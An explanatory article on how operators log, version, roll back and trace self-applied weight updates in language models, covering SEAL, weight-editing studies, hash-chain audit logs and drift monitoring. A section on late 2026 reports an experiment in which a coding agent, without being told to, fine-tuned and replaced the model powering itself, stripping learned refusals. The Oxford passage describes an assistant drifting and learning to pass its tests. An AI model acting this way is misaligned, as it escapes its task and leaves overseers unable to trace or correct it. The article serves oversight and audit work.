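# Logging, Versioning and Rollback of Self-Applied Weight Updates in Deployed Models

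## Self-applied weight updates and the records kept of them

If a language model can update its own weights after release, its operator has to record what changed and when (logging), keep the earlier versions (versioning), be able to return to one of them (rollback), and work out which change caused a given behavior (tracing). These tasks matter for accountability, which is a person's or organization's obligation to explain and justify its conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. A company can hardly explain a harmful answer if it cannot tell which version of its model produced the answer or who approved that version for use.

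### Weights, fine-tuning, checkpoints and adapters

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random and training adjusts them, as described in Transformer's January 2026 explainer *Teaching AI to learn*. A program gives the network some text, measures how badly it predicted the next word, calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the error (using the gradient), and moves each weight slightly in that direction. After enough repetitions, the weights encode what the model knows and how it behaves, including its tendency to refuse certain requests.

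Fine-tuning continues the training of an already trained model on a smaller and narrower set of texts. A checkpoint is a complete saved copy of the weights at one moment. An adapter is a small set of added weights trained while the original ones stay fixed. The best-known kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product the model adds to it, giving $W + BA$. Transformer compares this to a sticky note in a cookbook. Removing the adapter restores the original model, unless engineers have merged it into the base weights, which is roughly like copying the note into the printed recipe.

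A self-applied update is a change to a model's weights for which the model itself produced the training data, the training instructions or the edit. Systems vary widely in how much of the remaining work people do.

### One update in SEAL, step by step

The standard example is SEAL, a research system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built to let a model write its own study material. In their main experiment the model was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, and the material to learn was a passage from SQuAD, a collection of short texts with questions attached. One update runs like this:

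1. The model reads the passage together with a fixed instruction to list several implications of its content.
2. It writes a list of restatements, inferences and consequences. This text is the "self-edit".
3. A training program that the researchers wrote fine-tunes the model on the self-edit through a LoRA adapter. In their notation, $\theta' \leftarrow \mathrm{SFT}(\theta, \mathrm{SE})$: supervised fine-tuning turns the old weights $\theta$ and the self-edit into new weights $\theta'$.
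4. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing the passage. Its accuracy is the score of the self-edit.
5. The program repeats this for five self-edits per passage over 50 passages, then trains the original model to write more text like the best scorers.

The model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any update and 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passage alone. Training on self-edits raised accuracy to 39.7% when the model that wrote them had not yet gone through step 5, and to 47.0% after two rounds of step 5. Training on notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, gave 46.3%.

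A self-edit can also contain training settings. In a second experiment, on visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, a model with 1 billion weights chose the learning rate, the number of training passes and how to transform the example puzzles. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, up from 20%. However, the researchers tested only eight puzzles, chosen because good settings for them were known to exist, so the result is weak evidence for self-chosen settings in general.

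In SEAL, the same self-edit can have different effects on different versions of the model. Zweiger and colleagues point out that a self-edit's score depends on the weights at the time of training, so scores from an older version can mislead about the current one. A log entry that records the self-edit but not the parent version therefore omits part of what determined the update's effect.

Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) note in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* that the programmers of SEAL's released code chose to join the model's text to the original passage before training, so a record of the model's text alone would omit part of the training data. In their own follow-up, the model also wrote the instruction template and picked key settings. The results were mixed, with a peak accuracy of 45.1%, against 50.3% for the best human-written template. Each round tried 750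 self-edits, each on a clone of the current model, so a log for such a system has to distinguish versions that were only tried from versions that went into use. In one variant, the program kept a file of every template with its accuracy and gain, but the file was used to search for better templates, so there was no need to record anyone's approval.

A log entry about one update would also miss damage to what the model learned from earlier updates. When Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits one after another, accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. For example, an update on the ninth passage can reduce accuracy on the second.

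### Editing the weights without training

In SEAL, the model writes its own training material, and ordinary training updates the weights. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, removed the training step. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, a programming workspace with access to its own weights and its graded answers to practice maths problems, and let it test itself up to 20 times per session. The workspace rejected any code that computed gradients, so the model had to write code that changed its weights without them.

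The model's main fault was that many answers ran out of room before they finished. In one session it compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers, computed the direction $u$ that separated the two, and weakened by 5% what one early layer writes along that direction:

$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W$$

Accuracy on 490 problems not used in any session rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. In another session, a cruder edit raised one timing parameter by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type. Accuracy reached 63.8%, a gain of 6.6 points, which the paper reports as its main result.

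That larger gain came from a stricter procedure, in which the researchers' software tested each finished edit once on reserved problems before the model submitted or withdrew it. The model withdrew five times in eight such sessions. Smaller models in the same family, which worked without the outside test, did badly. The one with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

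The evidence is still preliminary. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reported on 26 November that the preprint had not been peer reviewed, that the newspaper had found no independent replication, and that the tests covered one model family and mostly maths. It also reported that every session started from the original weights, so gains do not accumulate across sessions. The "model in use" that only improves in the preprint's chart is therefore a series of replacements, each derived from the same parent. This history is much easier to record than a chain in which every version descends from the last.

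Fan and colleagues write that each change can be "read, compared and taken back like a commit", a commit being one recorded change in version-control software. The change to the timing parameter can be reversed without a backup, because subtracting 0.5 restores the old value, up to rounding. Another of their edits can't be reversed this way. In a copy of the model, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise, which cut the copy's accuracy to zero, and they asked the undamaged model to repair it. The undamaged model found the matrix and capped the outsized values there and in 19 other matrices. Capping discards the numbers it replaces, so the previous weights can be recovered only from a saved copy.

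The repair brought accuracy back to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Applying the same rule to only the faulty matrix gave 55.0%, so the other 19 changes had lowered accuracy by 22 points. The researchers could measure this because the edit was short code over named matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't provide such a breakdown. The repaired rows also bore no statistical resemblance to the originals, so a repair can restore much of a model's performance without restoring its earlier weights.

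Shortly before, Rikiya Takehi of MIT and his collaborators had reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, fixed a bug in a far smaller model by changing the smaller model's weights, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*. Such an edit is not self-applied, but it needs the same log entry as one that is, plus the name and version of the editing model.

### Memory files and retrieval

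Many products seem to learn from their users without any change to the model's weights. A chatbot that recalls a user's name is usually reading a stored note. Claude, for instance, stores chat information in a separate database and consults it as it would a web link or an attached file, according to Transformer. Retrieval is similar in that a program looks up documents and adds them to the model's input along with the question.

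A mistake is harder to undo when it is stored in a model's weights than when it is stored in a document. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) observes that an operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. An operator who kept a checkpoint from before the pattern appeared can instead restore that checkpoint, but the model then loses everything it has learned since.

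A component described as memory may still change its weights. Google's Titans design has a "long-term memory module" beside a fixed core model, and the module adjusts its own weights in real time in response to surprising input. Test-time training, a method that SEAL draws on, adapts the weights to a single input and then discards the adaptation. This leaves nothing to roll back, but also no checkpoint of the version that produced the answer.

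### How common self-applied updates are in late 2026

Self-applied weight updates appear to be rare in deployed products. At the start of 2026, Transformer and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative both described the leading commercial models as having frozen weights, and the Oxford piece said large-scale learning after release was some way off. That October, Google Research publicized a "sleep" framework, in which a model periodically stops taking input, moves what it learned during use into its slower-changing weights, and trains on examples it generates. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* stresses that the method follows training rules that people define, and describes its use in Google's products as a later possibility.

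Developers themselves routinely retrain models. They collect feedback, in some products directly from user traffic, then fine-tune, test and release a new version. Staff start the process and decide what to release. AI systems do a growing share of the work. CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development in September, still under human supervision. That work goes into a successor and does not change the Claude that customers are using.

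Models have started weight updates on their own initiative in controlled tests. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes a coding agent that was given a routine software-maintenance task. Without being told to train anything, it fine-tuned and replaced the open model that powered both the application under maintenance and future instances of the agent itself. The experiments also showed that such training can remove learned refusals and embed information that someone could later extract. Irregular links the risk to agents that have access to weights, training tools and a way to deploy a new model. The tests give little indication of how often this happens in ordinary use, but they show that logs written by the official training pipeline will miss updates an agent makes by another route.

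All of this depends on what companies choose to disclose. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says there is little transparency about how often even supposedly fixed models change.

### Why a safety evaluation describes a snapshot

The Oxford piece gives the main argument for caring about these records before such updates become common. When a government safety institute tests a model $M$ and writes a report, the report is useful to the public because the released model is also $M$. If the model learns after release, the report still describes $M$ while users are using $M'$, and later $M''$.

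It describes an imaginary coding assistant that learns from whether users accept its suggestions. Security professionals object to its refusals, often with good reason, and the assistant learns that saying yes tends to satisfy people. Its threshold for refusing drifts without any attack and without any decision by the developer. Continuous testing does not reliably detect this drift, because the assistant also learns from the tests and may learn to pass them.

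*In-Cell Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from an engineering perspective. It argues that learning after release is limited by "loss of certification" rather than computing time. A released model has benchmark reports, integration tests, outside sign-offs and reviews by red teams (testers who play the attacker), and each of these refers to one specific set of weights.

The argument proves that a report loses its guarantee once the weights change, but not that the model has got worse, and the Oxford piece measures no drift. How much a weight change affects behavior varies widely. When Fan and colleagues were choosing how strongly to damage their copy, moderate noise in those eight rows left accuracy about the same (70.8%, compared with 69.8% before), while noise ten times stronger in the same rows reduced it to zero. One Oxford proposal, to limit how far a deployed model may drift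 from its tested state before someone must retest it, therefore depends heavily on what the limit measures.

Its claim that versioning becomes continuous, with no natural point at which a changed model becomes a new version, also seems too strong, because computers write weights in discrete steps and an operator can number every one. The operator won't have the capacity to test every numbered version, so somebody has to set a policy on which ones get tested.

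### What logging, versioning, rollback and tracing need from one another

An update log records the data, settings, parent version, time and authorization for each weight change. Versioning gives every set of weights its own identifier and keeps enough information to rebuild it. Rollback returns the deployed model to an earlier version. Tracing identifies the update or training example that produced a given behavior.

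Suppose a retailer's support model updates its own weights once a day from Monday to Friday, and on Saturday it promises a customer a refund that the company does not offer. To trace the error, the operator needs a version identifier stored with the answer, a saved copy of each version, and a log of the updates. The operator runs the same question through each saved version and finds that the false promise first appears in Wednesday's version. The log contains Wednesday's training data, in which the model had misread a policy page.

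Rolling back to Tuesday's version removes Wednesday's faulty update, but it also removes Thursday's and Friday's. Removing only Wednesday's update is difficult because the later updates were computed from weights that Wednesday's had already changed. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), which trains facts into a model one at a time, writes $\Delta_i$ for the update that turns weights $\theta_{i-1}$ into $\theta_i$. In this notation Wednesday's update is $\Delta_3$, and subtracting it from Friday's weights gives a model that no training run produced and nobody has tested.

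The operator could instead restart from Tuesday and repeat Thursday's and Friday's updates. With self-applied updates, there are two ways to do this, and they can produce different models. The operator can reuse the training texts in the log, which were written by a model that already had Wednesday's error. Or the operator can have the restored model write new texts, but then Thursday's update may teach something different from what the log describes.

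A rollback changes the version, so it needs its own log entry. The entries for the withdrawn versions also have to stay, because they are needed to explain Saturday's answer. The authorization field is harder to fill. If the model submitted Wednesday's update by itself, the log can contain a perfect description of the change and still not name a person who approved it. Fan and colleagues are enthusiastic about models that upgrade themselves, but they want a person to confirm every self-made version before anyone uses it.

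## Formal designs for a tamper-evident update log

The retailer's record of Wednesday's update is useful on Saturday only if it contains enough to reconstruct the update and nobody has rewritten it since. Several researchers have designed such records, and most of the designs use a hash chain, which makes later alterations visible. The published tests are small and used either a simulated classifier or ordinary fine-tuning on data that people supplied, so how well the designs work for a language model that trains itself remains unsettled.

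### What one update record contains

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) lists what an organization should record at each stage of a model's life. For fine-tuning, the list covers the dataset version, the approvals for its use, the training settings, the test results and the decision to release, including who made it and under what conditions.

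A self-applied update needs more than this, because the model wrote the dataset. The origin of the data is then one version of the model, responding to one prompt, with one set of random choices. A full record of Wednesday's update might look like this:

| Field | Entry for Wednesday's update |
|---|---|
| Parent version | Fingerprint of Tuesday's weights |
| Prompt | The instruction to write study notes, with the refund policy page as it stood that day |
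| Generated data | Every note the model wrote, including those the program discarded |
| Random seeds | The starting numbers for text generation and for the order of training examples |
| Filter or reward | The rule that selected notes, and each note's score |
| Training settings | Learning rate, number of passes, adapter size, version of the training code |
| Resulting version | Fingerprint of Wednesday's weights |
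| Test results | The tests, their versions and the scores |
| Authorization | The person who approved the update, or the standing policy that allowed it and the person responsible for that policy |

A computer derives its "random" choices from a number called a seed, so reusing the seed repeats the choices. The log should include the discarded notes because the filter shapes what the model learns. In SEAL, for example, a log of only the winning self-edits would omit the comparison used to select them.

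Ordinary training software is more likely to omit authorization than any other field. Ojewale and colleagues want human decisions logged as separate entries. The entry for an approval, or for a waiver of a normal requirement, names the person responsible and gives the reason, the versions covered and any limits on use. Their common format also has an "actor" field for whoever or whatever caused an event, but for a self-applied update that may be the model itself. For high-risk uses, they suggest a stricter rule that a deployment entry is acceptable only if an approval entry precedes it. They also want the log to list the people with authority to roll the model back.

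### How a hash chain exposes alterations

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string that serves as the file's fingerprint. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint.

Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, uses such a function to link the successive versions of a model that keeps learning:

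$$h_0 = \mathrm{Hash}(W_0), \qquad h_t = \mathrm{Hash}\big(W_t \,\|\, h_{t-1} \,\|\, \mathrm{Hash}(B_t)\big)$$

Here $W_t$ denotes the weights after update $t$, $B_t$ the data for that update, and $\|$ concatenation. Each fingerprint depends on the one before it.

Suppose the log has ten records and someone changes the weights stored under record 3. Recomputing the fingerprint $h_3$ now gives a different value. Each fingerprint is computed partly from the one before it, so $h_4$ through $h_{10}$ change too, and only $h_1$ and $h_2$ stay the same. Nagaraj tested this on a ten-step chain by adding 0.01 to the weights at step 3, and all eight fingerprints from step 3 to step 10 changed. This outcome follows from the properties of the hash function, so the test mainly confirms that the code works.

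The check works only if an outside party already holds the original $h_{10}$. If the log is kept only on the operator's computers, an auditor can check that its entries agree with one another but has no independent record to compare them with. The operator therefore has to give the outside party the latest fingerprint regularly. Each handover makes later changes to the existing entries detectable, but entries added since the last handover remain unprotected.

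Before Nagaraj's formula can serve as an update log, its records also need a parent field and a fingerprint of the weights alone. The formula puts the full weights into every hash, so an auditor who wants to recompute $h_3$ needs a complete copy of $W_3$ or a way to rebuild it by replaying the training. The order of the records also does not always match the ancestry of the versions. If the retailer rolls back from Friday's version to Tuesday's, the next update descends from Tuesday's weights, but its record comes after Friday's in the chain. The restored weights would also get a new chain fingerprint, even though they are identical to Tuesday's, because the preceding record is different.

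### Measuring drift in behavior

A fingerprint shows that two versions differ but gives no idea of how much. Nagaraj writes for model risk management, the practice of validating a model before a firm relies on it for decisions such as lending, and wants a measure that could tell a validator when an old approval no longer fits. When the firm and the validator approve a model, they fix a set of reference inputs. After every update, software gives these inputs to the old and new versions and computes the behavioral divergence:

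$$\delta_t = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{y} p_{t-1}(y \mid x_i)\, \log \frac{p_{t-1}(y \mid x_i)}{p_t(y \mid x_i)}$$

The $x_i$ are the $m$ reference inputs, and $p_t(y \mid x_i)$ is the probability that version $t$ gives answer $y$ to input $x_i$. Suppose one reference question is whether an opened item qualifies for a refund. Tuesday's version answers yes with probability 0.1 and no with probability 0.9, and Wednesday's answers yes with probability 0.4 and no with probability 0.6. The question adds $0.1\log(0.1/0.4) + 0.9\log(0.9/0.6) \approx 0.23$ to the total. A question that both versions answer with the same probabilities adds zero. With a language model, $y$ ranges over every possible text, so in practice an operator would have to use questions with a few fixed answers or estimate the sum from samples.

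Nagaraj measures behavior because the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect. In a simulation, a change along the gradient altered behavior about 2.3 times as much as a change of the same size at right angles to the gradient. Nagaraj notes that the ratio depends on the setup, but the general point agrees with Fan and colleagues' noise tests.

The design adds up these divergence measurements over successive updates and sends the validator a log packet only when the total since the last packet passes a threshold $\epsilon$. In simulations of 500 training steps, a frozen model produced no packets, a slowly learning one 29, and one that learned ten times faster 128.

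This rule is reasonable for summarizing a long stream of tiny changes, but bad for deciding whether to record an update. In the slow simulation, 471 of the 500 steps produced no packet of their own. In the full design, the software computes the chain fingerprint when it sends a packet, and read literally, the data term then covers only the data for that one step. The rule doesn't save much computing either, because the software has to run the reference inputs after every step to check whether the total has passed the threshold.

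The total also depends heavily on the choice of reference inputs. If the retailer's set has no question about refunds, Wednesday's update might add almost nothing to the total. The total can also be larger or smaller than the model's actual difference from the approved version. For example, a model that changes and then changes back accumulates a large total while behaving exactly as it did on the day of approval. The operator therefore also needs to compare the current model directly with the approved version.

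### When to call in a person

To decide when drift needs attention, Nagaraj borrows the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, from statistical monitoring:

$$C_0 = 0, \qquad C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + \delta_t - \kappa)$$

The constant $\kappa$ is the divergence expected from a normal update. Updates that diverge less than this lower the running score towards zero, and updates that diverge more raise it. For example, if $\kappa$ is 2 and the divergences from Monday to Thursday are 1, 3, 5 and 4, the scores are 0, 1, 4 and 6. With an alarm level of 5, the alarm goes off on Thursday, although Thursday's update diverged less than Wednesday's. The test is meant to catch a run of somewhat unusual updates that might each pass alone.

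The lower of two alarm levels requires 24 hours of shadow testing, in which the new version runs alongside the old one, and the higher requires a person to sign off. The operator sets both levels by deciding how many false alarms to tolerate. Nagaraj suggests about one per 250 business days for the lower level.

In the simulation, the alarm never went off in 150 runs of 5,000 normal steps each. Nagaraj then added a constant push to the weights from step 50 onwards. The alarm went off seven steps later for the weakest push, one step later for a stronger one and immediately for the strongest. The simulation tested only the lower alarm level, not the one that brings in a person.

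All of these simulations used a three-class classifier with 24 weights and 80 reference inputs. Nagaraj describes them as checks that the mathematics behaves as derived, and they can't support much more than that. With so few weights and 80 inputs, almost any weight change will show up in at least one answer. A language model has billions of weights and can answer an unlimited range of questions, so a change can much more easily leave the reference answers unchanged.

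The proposed log packet has six fields: the chain fingerprint, the time, the total divergence, the CUSUM score, a measure of how much the weights are fluctuating, and a measure of how far they are from the approved set. It has no field for the training text, the settings or an approver. An operator could use it for monitoring alongside the full record, but not as a replacement for it.

### AuditableLLM and the cost of logging every step

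For a test on an actual language model, the best evidence comes from Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AuditableLLM*. They added a logging layer to ordinary fine-tuning software. For each update, the layer stores an identifier, a description of the operation (its type, a label for the data and the reason for it), a fingerprint of the change in the weights, the previous chain fingerprint and the time. It then computes

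$$h_t = H\big(h_{t-1} \,\|\, H(\mu_t \,\|\, h_{\Delta\theta_t} \,\|\, t)\big)$$

where $\mu_t$ is the description, $h_{\Delta\theta_t}$ is the fingerprint of the weight change and the last $t$ is the time. Since the formula takes the fingerprint of the change and not the weights, an auditor can recompute the whole chain from the log alone. This solves the problem with Nagaraj's version, and it also lets a company submit to an audit without handing over its model.

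A chain protects only what goes into the hash. Li and colleagues' identifier, which can include the identity of the customer who requested an update, is separate from the description $\mu_t$ in the formula, so an implementation should repeat the identifier inside $\mu_t$. The description should also include the approver's name, the seeds and the test scores.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, to predict users' star ratings of films in the MovieLens dataset. They trained a LoRA adapter for 1,000 steps on a single consumer graphics card and wrote one 611-byte record to the log per step. Training took 63.0 seconds with the log and 59.6 without it, a slowdown of 5.7%, or 3.4 milliseconds per step. Accuracy was 55.2% with the log and 55.4% without.

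They also ran 20 trials each of deleting, reordering and corrupting records in a 1,000-entry log. The verification program found the first bad record every time, in about 0.04 seconds. As with Nagaraj's ten-step chain, correct code guarantees this result.

The overhead measurements are more informative, because Nagaraj considers logging every step impractical at scale. Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle, since a million records at 611 bytes each would fill about 0.6 gigabytes. Time could be an obstacle for larger updates. Computing fingerprints accounted for 97% of the slowdown, and an adapter typically contains less than 1% of a model's weights. At the same speed, fingerprinting every weight would take at least a hundred times as long, or about a third of a second per step. But a self-applied update usually consists of many training steps, and an operator who wants to know what the whole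 update did can write one record when it finishes and compute the fingerprints only once.

Finding anything in the log may be harder than storing it. Ojewale and colleagues warn that continuous training and monitoring can generate millions of records, which people can use only with tools that summarize them and pick out anomalies. They present a small open-source program that attaches to common training software and records the learning rate, batch size, seed and latest scores in a hash-chained file. A separate command prompts an approver for a name, a reason and the scope of the approval, and records the answers in the same file. A reviewer can then see in one sequence whether an approval came before or after a deployment. They leave it to future research to determine whether auditors would work well with such a file.

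Formal designs can also handle models that pass through several companies. A hospital that fine-tunes a vendor's model may have no right to see the vendor's training records. The vendor can instead publish a signed reference to an entry in its own log, together with the model's version and fingerprint. The hospital can then record that entry as the parent of its first update without seeing the vendor's records.

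### Updates that never reach the log

A hash chain protects a log's integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the entries since the operator committed to them. Accountability also requires completeness, meaning that every update has an entry. If Wednesday's update was never logged, the chain from Tuesday's entry to Thursday's can still be valid.

The designers acknowledge that these logs depend on the operator to record its updates. Ojewale and colleagues describe a verified timeline as complete "relative to the stored log". Nagaraj's logging design assumes that the firm reports faithfully. Li and colleagues assume an "honest-but-curious" operator, meaning one that carries out its updates as prescribed but might later try to change or remove records. Their guarantees hold only if the operator has connected its training software to the log, and they exclude an operator that is dishonest from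 the start.

Even an honest operator may keep an incomplete log of self-applied updates. If an agent retrains a model on its own initiative, as in Irregular's experiment, the operator could log its official pipeline flawlessly and not know that the agent's update was missing.

An auditor can catch many such cases by computing the fingerprint of the weights that are serving customers and comparing it with the latest entry in the log. If the two differ, the weights were changed without a record. The operator can also set its serving software to reject weights unless they have both a logged fingerprint and an approval. That would have stopped an unlogged replacement of the kind Irregular saw, provided the agent could not change the serving software.

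Checking logged fingerprints against the running model's weights requires access to the model, which Li and colleagues' auditors do not normally have. Their verification program therefore makes this check optional. Without it, an auditor can confirm that the log is unaltered but has no independent evidence that it describes the model in use. Li and colleagues suggest trusted time-stamping services and secure hardware to address this problem, but leave both to later work.

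Testing a model's answers from outside is less intrusive than fingerprinting its weights, but Nagaraj proves that monitoring alone cannot detect arbitrarily small changes to a model, and concludes that periodic direct audits remain necessary. Even the smallest edit to the weights changes their fingerprint, which is a strong reason to give some outside party access to the weights.

### Whether the logged data produced the weights

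A complete and unaltered log could still be wrong about how an update was produced. The chain links training data to weights by putting both in one record, but this does not show that training the parent version on that data would produce those weights.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, tackled this problem before self-updating language models were a practical concern. They wanted a company to be able to prove that it had trained a model itself, for instance in a dispute over a stolen one. During training, the company saves the weights every $k$ steps and records which examples it used at each step, a signature of those examples and the training settings. A verifier later picks some of the saved checkpoints, repeats the next $k$ steps and compares the result $W'_{t+k}$ with the recorded $W_{t+k}$. The step passes if

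$$d(W'_{t+k},\, W_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance between weights and $\delta$ is now a tolerance, unrelated to Nagaraj's divergence. The tolerance is necessary because the same calculation on different hardware gives slightly different numbers. To save computing, the verifier checks only the largest changes in each pass through the data.

The method extends to a model that starts from an earlier one. The starting weights need their own proof, which may depend on another, and so on back to a random start. Under the formula of Jia and colleagues, the chance that the whole sequence passes is the product of the chances for each link. This is a problem for a model that updates every day, because if an honest update passes 99% of the time, a sequence of 100 passes only about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). A verifier can reuse the results of earlier checks,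 but the tolerance would still have to be generous enough that honest updates very rarely fail.

The original paper argued that faking a proof would take at least as much work as training the model. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) challenged this within months. Fang, Jia and colleagues, including several of the original authors, then found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) that a dishonest company can defeat the verification. Part of the difficulty is that nobody has modeled hardware noise precisely enough to choose a tolerance that accepts all honest steps and rejects all others. The team concluded that a provably robust version would require solving open problems in the theory of deep learning.

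*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points to a more basic limit, which applies even to honest companies. A successful check shows that the recorded step could have produced the next checkpoint, but does not prove that it did. This may be enough for the retailer, whose investigators want to know whether Wednesday's notes could have led to Wednesday's weights. Repeating the training is a sensible way to test that when nobody has a motive to fake the record. But a successful check is weak evidence against a company that disputes what it did.

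Even if repeating the training reproduced Wednesday's weights exactly, it would not explain Saturday's false promise. Ojewale and colleagues write that audit trails offer "not causal explanation". In their example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank still has to analyze its records and interview staff to find out why. In the retailer's log, the notes that misread the refund policy are an obvious possible cause. But the same update may have included hundreds of other notes, and a filter that favored answers customers liked could have encouraged generous promises without any misreading. To tell which explanation is right, someone has to change one factor, train again from Tuesday's weights and check whether the model still makes the promise.

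## Ways of storing earlier versions so that they can be restored

To retrain from Tuesday's weights, the retailer must still have those weights or be able to rebuild them. A fingerprint in the log identifies a version but doesn't contain it. Operators have four main ways of keeping earlier versions within reach:

| Method | What the operator stores for each update | What the operator can restore exactly | Main cost |
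|---|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint | Every weight | Any saved version | Storage |
| Separate adapter | A small set of added weights | The base model and any saved adapter | Extra computation in use |
| Replay from a log | The training data, its order, the seeds and the settings | Any version after a saved checkpoint, on matching hardware and software | Repeating the training |
| In-cell update | Small shifts within the rounding error of a 4-bit model | The released 4-bit file | Limited room for new knowledge |

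### Full checkpoints

The simplest method is to save every weight after every update. At 2 bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes. With one update a day, the retailer would fill about 51 terabytes a year. An operator making 200 updates a day would fill 28 terabytes a day, or roughly 10 petabytes a year. The advantage is that an operator can restore a version just by loading a file, and the restored weights match the originals bit for bit.

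Saved weights are enough to run the model, but not always enough to continue training exactly as before. The optimizer, the part of the training program that sets the size of each weight change, may carry information from one step to the next. The widely used Adam optimizer keeps two running averages for every weight it trains. In one experiment in *In-Cell Learning*, these averages took up 10.5 gigabytes for a model with 1.4 billion trainable weights. At 4 bytes per average, a 70-billion-weight model would need another 560 gigabytes per checkpoint. An operator who starts every update with a fresh optimizer can leave the averages out of the checkpoint.

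Deleting old checkpoints saves space, but a customer may complain about an answer months after receiving it. If the version that gave the answer has been deleted, nobody can rerun the question on it. When deciding how long to keep checkpoints, operators should therefore consider how late complaints tend to arrive as well as the price of storage.

### Separate adapters, and how merging them removes the easy undo

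Saving adapters takes much less storage than saving full copies of the weights. A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns has about 67.1 million weights. A rank-16 LoRA adapter for it consists of an 8,192 by 16 matrix and a 16 by 8,192 matrix, which together have 262,144 weights, or 0.39% as many. If that ratio held across the whole 70-billion-weight model, each saved adapter would take up about 0.55 gigabytes, and a day's 200 adapters would take up 109 gigabytes instead of 28 terabytes.

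*Macaron-V1* (2026) describes a self-improving system that trains specialist adapters on a frozen base. A version of the model proposes tasks beyond its current ability and attempts them, and the training program uses the graded attempts to update the adapters. A component called MindForge records the training jobs, selected attempts and test runs for each model version. The base, the adapters and the surrounding software are released on separate schedules, so three version numbers are needed to identify the system that answered a customer.

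*On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (2026) compares removable behavior weights with ordinary fine-tuning. Unloading the removable weights restores the frozen core exactly, while the fine-tuned model has to be repaired with approximate methods, in most cases without access to its original checkpoint. This setup favors the removable weights, because an operator who had kept the checkpoint could also restore the original model exactly after fine-tuning. Removable weights still have a practical advantage, because the deployed model keeps using the original weights and the operator doesn't have to remember to save them.

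Operators often merge an adapter into the base weights to save computation on every word and to have a single file to distribute. Subtracting the adapter later may not restore the original weights, because computers round weights when they store them. For example, near the number 1, the common 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent 0.9961, 1 and 1.0078, but nothing in between. Suppose a weight is exactly 1 and the adapter adds 0.003. The sum, 1.003, rounds to 1. Subtracting 0.003 then gives 0.997, which rounds to 0.9961 instead of the original 1.

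In a model with weights rounded to 4 bits, merging can also change behavior noticeably. *In-Cell Learning* reports that a small model taught with adapters answered 95.5% of a set of factual questions correctly while the adapters stayed separate, but only 90.9% after they were merged. An operator who tests the model with a separate adapter and then deploys the merged version is therefore using an untested model.

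When each adapter is trained on top of the previous one, the operator again cannot remove Wednesday's update without first removing Thursday's, which depends on it. Training every adapter separately on the original base avoids this, but then no update can build on an earlier one.

The space saved by storing adapters also shrinks as the stack grows. For the 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, 256 rank-16 adapters contain as many weights as the matrix itself. At 200 updates a day, the stack would reach that size on the second day, so the operator would soon have to merge the adapters. Saving a full checkpoint before each merge lets the operator restore the earlier weights.

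### Replay from a log

An operator can do without most checkpoints if repeating the recorded training reproduces the same weights. The verifiers in *Proof-of-Learning* had to allow small mismatches because different hardware gives slightly different numbers. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2026) showed that a replay can match every bit if the hardware and software stay the same. The replay was meant to remove the influence of particular training examples after someone asks for their deletion, which is close to what the retailer wants to do with Wednesday's notes.

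The system writes a 32-byte record for every microbatch, the small group of examples that the computer processes at one time. Each record contains:

- the random seed (8 bytes)
- the learning rate (4 bytes)
- the number of the training step (4 bytes)
- the length of the microbatch (2 bytes)
- a marker showing whether the weights change after this microbatch (2 bytes)
- a check value for the list of examples (8 bytes)
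- a check value for detecting corruption (4 bytes)

The identifiers of the examples are stored in a separate list. For Pythia 2.8B, an open model with about 2.8 billion weights, the records took up 0.65 megabytes and the list 3.45 megabytes, which together is 0.037% of the size of one 11.1-gigabyte checkpoint. The operator also has to keep the training text and some checkpoints, and Abdullah X gives no total size for the whole system.

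An exact replay requires that the operator started recording before the training began and has a checkpoint, including the optimizer state, from before the first affected example. The replay must process the examples in the same order and groups and reset the random number generators for every microbatch. It also needs the same kind of processor, the same software versions, and settings that make each calculation run the same way every time.

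The replay deletes an example by replacing it with a dummy text that has zero weight in training, so all the other examples keep their original positions. The training program adds up the errors on the examples instead of averaging them, because removing an example from an average would change the influence of the rest. If deletion empties every microbatch in a training step, the replay skips that step, because some optimizers change the weights even without data.

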